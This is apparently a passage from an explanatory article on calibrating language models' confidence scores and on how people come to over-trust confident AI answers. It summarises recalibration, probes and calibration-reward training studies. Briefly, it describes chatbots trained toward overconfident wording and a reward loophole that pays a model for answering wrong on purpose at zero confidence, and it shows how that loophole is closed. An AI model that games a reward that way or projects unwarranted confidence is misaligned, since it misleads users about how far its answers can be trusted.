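Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and chat. Part of this training usually rewards whole answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward in the same example is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so the best strategy is always to give the likelier answer, and the token probabilities no longer reflect the 70%. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this effect.

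Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change in six open models on multiple-choice academic questions, using the probabilities of the option letters. They tested the instruction-tuned versions with and without the chat format's speaker marks. These are the ECEs:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
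| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Calibration got worse in every model even though accuracy went up. Training after the base model caused most of the decline, and the chat format caused a little more. The comparison covers all of that training at once, so it can't show which step was responsible.

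However, base models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated. When asked for a percentage for each option, the base models had ECEs of 0.17 to 0.52. The tuned models in the chat format did worse, at 0.41 to 0.71.

Human preferences are another likely cause. Many developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its ratings to train the chatbot. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models often give higher ratings to answers that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. Training on such ratings rewards a chatbot more for saying "95%" than "60%". This explanation applies directly to stated confidence, while the loss of the 70% in the example above concerns token scores.

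Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that grading adds to the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that most benchmarks count answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. OpenAI proposes penalizing wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is over 75%.

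This argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess at every question and still accurately report 10% confidence in its worst guesses. Right-or-wrong grading would neither penalize nor reward it for doing so.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing directly with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

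Rates differ widely between leading models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 400, a model with a 59% rate answers 236 wrongly and declines 164, while a model with a 4% rate answers 16 wrongly and declines 384.

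These figures measure abstention rather than calibration, because the rate is calculated without confidence scores. A model that answers everything has a rate of 100%, but it is still perfectly calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that answers scored at 20%, for example, are right 20% of the time. If a model declines 96% of the questions it would get wrong, its rate is 4%, even if it gives 99% confidence to every remaining wrong answer.

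## Correcting a badly calibrated score

A badly calibrated score can still be useful if its errors follow a pattern. If a model is right on 80% of the answers it scores at 95%, anyone who knows this can read "95%" as 80%. The corrections that need the least computation adjust scores in this way. Others gather more evidence about each answer or change the model itself. These need more computation, but they can also make the score better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

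| Correction | What it needs | Can it improve the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Tens to hundreds of graded answers | No |
| Comparison with rival answers | About ten requests per question | Yes |
| Internal probe | Model weights and thousands of graded answers | Yes |
| Training the model | Model weights, thousands of graded questions and far more computing | Yes |

### Recalibration

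Recalibration fits a formula to the scores and grades of a set of answers, then uses it to adjust the scores of new answers. It needs only the scores and the grades, so it works with closed models too.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for networks that classify images and documents. The method divides a network's logits by a number T, chosen to fit graded examples. For one network that sorted images into 100 categories, it cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.165 to 0.013.

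When a model states its confidence as a percentage, temperature scaling uses log-odds instead of logits. The odds of a score p are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by the temperature T and converts the result back to a percentage.

In the earlier example with 100 answers, scores of 95%, 80% and 50% went with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40%. Dividing the log-odds by 2 is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A score of 95% has odds of 19 to 1, which become 4.36 to 1, or 81%. A score of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 67%. A score of 50% has even odds and stays where it is. ECE falls from 0.16 to about 0.04. (The usual fitting method, which minimizes a logarithmic penalty, would choose a T of about 2.2 here.)

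The 50% group is still 10 points too high, and no value of T can move it. Nor can any T move a score from one side of 50% to the other. Platt scaling, an older method, solves this by adding an offset:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

With a = 0.62 and b = −0.44, the three scores become 80%, 60% and 39%, all within a point of the actual accuracy.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises, and it uses no fixed formula. It replaces each score with the accuracy of the answers that got it. If a higher score has lower accuracy than the score below it, the method merges the two and uses their combined accuracy. Suppose six of the ten answers scored 70% are right, but only four of the ten scored 75% are. Isotonic regression gives all 20 a score of 50%. In the main example, accuracy already rises with the score, so no scores are merged.

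| Correction | 95% becomes | 80% becomes | 50% becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.2185 | 0.657 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 2 | 81% | 67% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.194 | 0.657 |
| Platt scaling | 80% | 60% | 39% | 0.002 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Isotonic regression | 80% | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0.192 | 0.657 |

Recalibration usually doesn't change AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order. But isotonic regression can create ties when it merges scores, and temperature scaling can reorder answers to different questions when applied to the probabilities of three or more options, for the same reason that sampling temperature can.

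### What recalibration achieves with language models

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested all three methods on the stated confidence of 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions about school science and common misconceptions. Shen fitted each correction on 200 questions and tested it on the rest. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) ran a similar comparison on two small models, with half of the answers for fitting and half for testing. These are some of the ECEs from both:

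| Model and questions | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, science | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, obscure facts | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misconceptions | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, academic subjects | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, science | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of Shen's 22 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B on science, which was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling did badly when a model's stated confidence was high but its answers were right less than half the time, because the method can't lower scores below 50%. This limit affected eight of the 22 combinations.

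The low ECEs can be misleading. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science questions right, and its AUROC was 0.516, barely better than a coin flip. After Platt scaling, its scores reflect its low accuracy, but they are nearly useless for finding its mistakes. The best AUROC in the study was 0.655.

Shen then looked for cut-offs that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%, with 95% statistical confidence. Only three of the 22 combinations had one. In two of them, the model was accurate enough that the cut-off accepted more than 93% of its answers. The third cut-off was more useful. Qwen2.5 14B got 21.5% of the questions about misconceptions wrong, but only 14.2% of its answers above the cut-off were wrong. The remaining 56% of the questions had to go to a person.

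Platt scaling is a sensible default for stated confidence. Isotonic regression often matches it on expected calibration error (ECE), but in Shen's tests it reduced an average of 20 distinct scores to about five, leaving fewer possible cut-offs.

### Why a correction needs fresh questions

Isotonic regression got an ECE of 0 in the example because it replaced each score with the accuracy of its group. It would do the same for any data in which accuracy rises with the score, even if a group's accuracy was partly luck. Only ten answers had a score of 50%, and one more right answer would have raised their corrected score from 40% to 50%.

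Suppose the groups' true long-run accuracies are 80%, 60% and 40%. A correction fitted on 100 answers would miss them by about 6 percentage points on average, and one fitted on 1,000 would miss by about 2. Both errors are smaller than the original 16 points, but neither is 0. A fair test therefore fits the correction on one set of questions and measures ECE on another.

Changes in the questions cause larger errors, because the same score can mean much lower accuracy on harder questions. In Shen's tests, the best temperature (T) for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions about misconceptions. Using 8.94 on the science questions would turn a score of 95% into 58%, although the model got 88% of them right. On the combinations of model and task where temperature scaling could work, the average expected calibration error was 0.157 with one T for all models and tasks, and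 0.072 with a separate T for each combination.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested such moves more systematically. They had 13 models judge whether answers were correct on eight kinds of task, such as math, code and summaries, and applied corrections from one task to another. Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on just 16 graded answers from the new task. Each test used only 24 questions, so single results are noisy, but the gap is large.

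They also proved that nobody can guarantee calibration on a new task without grading some of its answers. Two tasks can have identical questions and scores but differ in how often the answers are right, and no method can tell them apart without grades. A change in overall accuracy also doesn't reliably show whether an old correction still works. Afrin and Shihab constructed two new tasks with the same scores and the same change in accuracy, and the old correction was perfect on one and off by 50 percentage points on the other.

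Some methods work without grades, despite that risk. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes one that learns from agreement between a model's own answers. When the language of the math problems changed after fitting, the method's average ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Its statistical guarantee doesn't cover such changes.

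### Comparing an answer with its rivals

Recalibration can't distinguish between two answers that both scored 95%, but asking the model how confident it is in other possible answers sometimes can. If it gives high confidence to several answers that can't all be true, its score for any one of them is probably unreliable.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, built a method called DINCO on this idea. The model answers a question, generates rival answers, and rates each one in a separate request. The software then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

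adjusted score = score ÷ (score + sum of the rivals' scores)

For example, a model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Dividing each score by the total gives an adjusted score of 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 50%. With three more birth years at 60% each, it would be 20%. If the total is below 1, the score doesn't change. A small second model checks how the answers relate, so that rewordings of the same answer aren't treated as competing answers.

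The separate requests matter because a model given all the candidates together can output numbers that add up to 100%, which hides the contradiction.

DINCO averages the adjusted score with an ordinary agreement score, because the two carry different information. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate matched the one it rated highest on only 592. These are the results for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions:

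| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Token score | 0.263 | 0.800 |
| Agreement, ten samples | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DINCO, text only | 0.161 | 0.605 |

DINCO needed no graded answers to get this result. In a test with Qwen3-8B, it used 32% more computation than ten-sample agreement, but agreement didn't match DINCO even with 100 samples.

The last row is relevant to closed models that don't return token probabilities. In that row, DINCO was better calibrated than agreement but much worse at ranking answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.697 for DINCO and 0.748 for agreement. Since recalibration can fix ECE but not ranking, users of closed models who have some graded answers may do better with a recalibrated agreement score.

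The method also does little when a model is confident in a false answer. If the model gives 95% to that answer and close to 0% to every alternative, the total is already about 100%, so the score barely changes.

### Internal probes

A probe takes as input the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. A basic probe averages these lists over the tokens in the response, multiplies each number in the averaged list by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Fitting the probe changes only the probe's weights, so the model's answers stay the same.

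Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a forecast would turn out right. For two general-purpose models from the GLM family, they trained the probes on 11,835 responses to 3,945 questions and tested them on 2,960 other responses.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
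| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The ECE comparison favors the probes, because they were trained on thousands of graded answers while the stated scores were left uncorrected. Platt scaling the stated scores would probably have closed much of the gap. It could not have raised their AUROC, so the probes' higher AUROC is stronger evidence that the activations hold extra information. But part of that advantage may come from reasoning that had already revealed the answer or the probability. With such responses removed, the AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and only 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the smaller difference could be due to chance.

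Calibration also depended on the probe's design. Probes that learned which tokens to focus on ranked Eternis-Forecaster's answers well but were consistently overconfident. Probes that measured how activations vary together ranked the answers about as well and were much better calibrated.

On unfamiliar questions, the probe for Eternis-Forecaster was still better calibrated than stated confidence, but by a smaller margin. Its ECE was 0.064 on sports news, against 0.089 for stated confidence, and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, against 0.178.

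Radharapu and colleagues found a case where the lead reversed. They trained probes for AI judges on about 23,000 comparisons. The probes minimized the Brier score and used only the activations at the last token. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, then of the probe:

| Judge | Familiar tasks with a correct answer | JudgeBench (unfamiliar) | RewardBench (unfamiliar, easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
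| Llama 8B | 0.174 → 0.075 | 0.188 → 0.119 | 0.038 → 0.145 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 → 0.028 | 0.107 → 0.059 | 0.027 → 0.106 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131 → 0.025 | 0.145 → 0.077 | 0.045 → 0.067 |

On RewardBench, the probes' confidence scores were too low because the probes had been trained on harder comparisons. The judges got most of the RewardBench comparisons right, so the high confidence they stated was closer to their actual accuracy. All six judges in the main tests, including three specially trained for judging, showed this reversal. Scores that are too low are safer than scores that are too high when a wrong verdict would do serious harm, but they send more work to human reviewers. Like any other correction, a probe needs to be checked on new questions.

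### Rewarding honest confidence

The most demanding approach is to train the model to produce better-calibrated confidence scores. If training rewards only correct answers, the reward doesn't depend on whether those scores are accurate.

A Brier-type penalty changes that. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is:

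p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term by choosing q, so the penalty is lowest when the model reports honestly, with q = p. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between the score and the outcome doesn't have this property. For p = 0.7, its average is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so it rewards a model for claiming certainty.

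On its own, the Brier penalty has a loophole. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% pays nothing, while an honest 70% costs 0.21 on average. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. The average reward is then:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

A model that states the true probability p that its answer is right scores p² on average. This score rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. For p = 0.7, stating 70% scores an average of 0.49 and stating 95% scores 0.43, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% scores 0.

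The logarithmic rule is proper, but it doesn't work here because its penalty, −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, has no upper limit. With p = 0.5, a model that reports its confidence honestly would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better to answer wrongly on purpose and report zero confidence, for a reward of 0.

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often have to guess. They tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets.

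| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to score its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When the team trained on math instead, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since telling the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty only lowered its ECE on similar questions from 0.37 to 0.34.

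But an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still poor. The derivation shows which policy earns the most reward on the training questions, but it can't guarantee that the model learns to judge its chances of being right on other questions. On unfamiliar question sets, the trained model still gave contradictory answers confidence scores that added up to more than 100%.

### Separating the answer from the number

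Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that using a single reward for both accuracy and calibration holds back accuracy. They prove that when a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in right answers, the changes that raise accuracy fastest also tend to make calibration worse. Their method, DCPO, uses a reward for correctness that affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward for calibration that affects only the confidence score tokens.

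They trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on five sets of math problems, with these averages:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Reward for right answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO was only slightly better calibrated than RLCR, so its main advantage over RLCR is accuracy. The same was true for code. On one set of programming problems, accuracy was 32.0% with the ordinary reward, 26.7% with RLCR and 31.4% with DCPO. ECE was 0.231 for RLCR and 0.223 for DCPO.

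DCPO's success is a little surprising, because its calibration reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It uses the plain distance between the stated score and a target that combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and the two parts count equally. The target is then 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one, and stating 85% gets a higher reward on average than stating the true 70%. Using only the share of right attempts would remove this incentive, but when Ma and colleagues tried it, ECE rose to 0.209. Good test results therefore don't show that a reward is highest for honest scores.

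A lighter form of training omits the reward for answers. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions and graded the answers. For each answer, they computed the Brier penalty for every possible score from 0 to 100 and averaged the penalties, weighting each by the probability the model gave that score. Training lowers this average, which, by the same derivation as above, is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the score closest to its true chance of being right.

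ConfTuner cut Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.480 to 0.041 on the kind of questions used in training. On four unfamiliar question sets, the average ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.125. Qwen2.5 7B, trained with the same penalty, improved much less, from 0.631 to 0.421 on familiar questions and from 0.315 to 0.254 on the others.

A model's confidence score can also be trained toward a target computed from repeated answers. Li, He and colleagues sampled ten answers per question in *From Sampling to Cognition* and set the target mainly by how many were right, with an adjustment for how much the wrong ones varied. For Llama 3 8B on familiar kinds of questions, ECE fell from 0.265 to 0.075, or to 0.102 without the adjustment.

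### Combining the methods

These corrections can also work together. Sarfati and colleagues repeated the DCPO training on Qwen3-8B and fitted probes and isotonic corrections to both the original model and the trained one. They tested everything with four attempts at each of 145 competition math problems, which were harder than the problems used to train the probes.

Before DCPO training, the probe was much better calibrated than the best alternative, an isotonic correction of the token scores, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270. After training, isotonic correction of the stated confidence, which takes fewer resources, was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143. The probe still ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, so it would suit someone looking for errors in a large set of answers. The corrected confidence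 would be the better choice when the percentage itself needs to be right.

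## Whether people trust the displayed confidence too much

In experiments, people often trust AI answers too much when they cannot check them, but they become much better at judging them when they quickly find out which answers were wrong. This matters because even a well-calibrated confidence score is of little use to people who misread it, and a badly calibrated score does less harm once people learn to discount it.

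These experiments measure three things. Belief is how likely a person thinks an answer is to be correct. Reliance is acting on the answer, for example by submitting it instead of looking it up. Over-reliance is acting on an answer that is wrong.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user thinks the answers have, on average, a 90% chance of being right, so her belief is 10 points too high. She accepts 70 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so her reliance is 85%. Her over-reliance is 75%, because she accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers. She also rejects 10 right answers, which is under-reliance. High reliance alone doesn't prove that people trust a system too much, since accepting nearly everything can be sensible when errors are rare and do little harm.

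### What people believe about an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, but no confidence score, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with confidence scores from the model's token probabilities, using the probabilities of the option letters for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for trivia.

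People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. They were also much worse than the models' own scores at separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Model and questions | AUROC, model's score | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, academic subjects | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, academic subjects | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' scores therefore contained information about errors that was missing from their explanations. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging the answers.

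People may have overestimated the models' accuracy by more than they would in ordinary use. The researchers chose questthat covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Anyone who expected a model's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people ranked the answers so poorly.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. People gave the highest estimates when the text began "I am sure", lower ones when it began "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest when it began "I am not sure". They also gave higher estimates for longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that contained only the answer and a phrase about certainty.

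Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a low score. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This selection simulated an assistant whose wording consistently matches its confidence, but no participant used one.

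Participants' improved beliefs didn't make their answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so even when they recognized a doubtful answer, they had no good way to find a better one.

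### How people respond to confident wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured reliance with a game about the capitals of little-known countries. The 25 participants saw each question with only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…", and chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later.

Participants relied on answers nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and also when it was plain, such as "The answer is…". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. People therefore seem to treat an answer with no sign of doubt as a confident one. This matters because the 2023 models in the study rarely expressed doubt unless the prompt asked for it.

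Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar test with bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 participants for each language pair. Participants again saw only the beginning of each reply, and on average they relied on emphatic openings 65% of the time. The study used different phrases and participants, so the lower figure doesn't show that people have become more careful.

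| Language | Reliance on emphatic openings | Emphatic GPT-4o answers that were wrong | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column multiplies the other two to estimate how often an emphatic answer is both wrong and accepted, which nobody observed directly. The estimate assumes that people accept wrong emphatic answers as often as right ones, and it combines reliance rates from geography trivia with error rates from academic questions.

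Expressions of doubt also had less effect in Japanese. The same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so a translated display needs its own test.

### Whether people learn to discount a bad score

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. Their 200 participants watched moving dots of different colors, then saw which color an AI said had the most dots and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the result, earning one cent for each correct judgment. Each color had the same number of dots, so only the percentage could help participants judge the AI's answer.

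The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but the scores followed different patterns:

| Condition | Typical score, right verdicts | Typical score, wrong verdicts | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

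Participants adapted to overconfident and underconfident scores about as well as to the standard ones. In the overconfident condition, they at first judged 62% of the AI's wrong verdicts to be right, but this fell to 19% by the last ten trials. Participants only judged whether the AI was right, so the experiment didn't measure whether they would act on its verdicts.

Li and Steyvers described this learning with a formula that has the same form as Platt scaling:

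believed log-odds = b + w × displayed log-odds

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to the displayed score. After each trial, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the believed probability. The difference, multiplied by a learning rate, is added to b. The change in w is also multiplied by the displayed log-odds.

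The researchers estimated that people started with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, so they read a displayed 50% as about 65%. If the AI is then wrong, the difference is −0.65, and with a learning rate of 0.2, b falls by 0.13 to 0.47. The person would read the next 50% as about 62%. The value of w stays the same this time because the log-odds of 50% are zero.

Reversed scores were harder because people had to learn a negative w. In that condition, 44% of participants stayed at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions. Their estimated w ended near zero, so they had mostly stopped using the score but hadn't learned to read it backward.

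Real models' confidence scores are much harder to learn from. In this experiment, someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and the researchers' settings imply an AUROC above 0.99. For the stated confidence of real models, AUROC is often nearer 0.7. Participants also received 50 immediate corrections in a row, which most users don't get.

Zhou and colleagues found that people recovered less fully from overconfidence than from underconfidence in a version of their game with feedback. Over 50 rounds, players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. One group of 25 saw five wrong answers with emphatic wording during the first 20 rounds. Another saw five right answers with doubtful wording. In all the remaining rounds, the wording matched whether the answer was right.

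The first group relied on emphatic answers that were wrong 73% of the time. Once the wording became accurate, this group chose correctly in 86% of rounds, compared with 98% for the group that had seen false doubt. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't making an effort.

These results can be reconciled with those of Li and Steyvers. Their overconfident AI followed the same pattern throughout, so people could learn it once and keep applying it. In the capitals game, emphatically worded answers were sometimes wrong at first and then always right, so applying what people learned in the early rounds was a mistake later. A confidence score may cause a similar problem if a software update changes what it means.

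Miscalibrated scores may even be useful for training people. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compared three groups of 100 people who sorted cases into "blast" and "non-blast". One group saw an AI's overly cautious probabilities, another saw recalibrated probabilities from the same AI, and the third saw only its category predictions. As the title indicates, the miscalibrated AI improved people's calibration. Improving people's calibration is a different goal from helping them decide whether to accept a particular AI answer.

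### What happens without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could recognize a bad adviser without being told the right answers. It did not test displayed confidence scores. In its third experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions, then reconsidered five of them after advice from an AI assistant. Some had a conversation with the assistant, and others saw only a one-line hint giving an answer.

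For the first four questions, a helpful assistant always supported the right answer and an unhelpful one always supported a wrong answer. About half the students learned the right answer after each question. On the fifth, both assistants supported a wrong answer to a question that the student had originally answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Everyone who followed this advice was therefore over-relying on it:

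| Earlier advice | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Students who got feedback were much less likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong before. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Feedback also had a drawback, because two-thirds of the students who had seen the assistant get everything right followed it when it was later wrong.

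An earlier experiment in the study used a final question on which each student had been unsure. Without feedback, between 88% and 90% followed the assistant's advice, whether it had previously been always right, right half the time or always wrong. The students were still somewhat aware of the difference. When rating how often the assistant said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the one that was always right 3.0 and the one that was always wrong 4.0.

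These assistants were told to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as possible and were allowed to use false information, so ordinary chatbots may be less persuasive. The hints are closer to a simple display, and people followed them much less often. The study can't show how a percentage next to the answer would have changed the results.

### Numbers, words and warnings

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares confidence displayed as a percentage, a category label and a sentence. It cites studies of older AI systems in which percentages improved people's performance and helped them trust the AI to the right degree. Sentences may be easier to understand, but people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. People's behavior also depends heavily on how a language model phrases uncertainty.

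More detailed displays don't necessarily help people find errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three levels of detail. Showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. Showing it for relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, although they didn't agree with the AI more often. Showing it for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

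Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that highlighting tokens had a different effect. Their 400 participants first answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was often deliberately wrong, and answered again. For some participants, the software highlighted every token with a probability below about 61%, using a stronger color below about 37%.

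On the logic questions, highlighting made people follow wrong advice less often, but it also tended to make them follow right advice less often. A version that hinted at the answer without stating it had a similar effect. In the bean task, highlighting made people less likely to adopt good advice fully.

Both problems reduced people's accuracy. On the logic questions, participants got 36.0% right on their own and 46.1% after seeing the advice. If they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it, they would have reached 62.1%.

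Only one of the changes that Bo and colleagues tested improved people's choices overall, and it was a reminder to verify the information because the AI might lack context. On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed less wrong advice and more right advice, but it brought no such improvement in the bean task. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, and a reminder could lose its effect once people have seen it hundreds of times.

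General warnings can lower trust without making it more accurate. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the short warning "AI can make mistakes" with detailed information about the risks of language models. The 500 participants read chatbot answers to health questions, then rated their trust in AI for health information. Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 with the detailed information and 3.13 with only the short warning.

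The detailed information didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Their confidence ratings averaged 3.85 with it and 3.97 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether people would accept fewer wrong answers. A warning that is the same for every answer doesn't identify the wrong ones, so it can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it prompts them to check.

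### Choices for someone designing a display

The evidence supports a few choices, although no experiment here tested them all together:

- Label the number as the chance that this answer is correct, and recalibrate it before showing it. People interpret phrases such as "very confident" differently.
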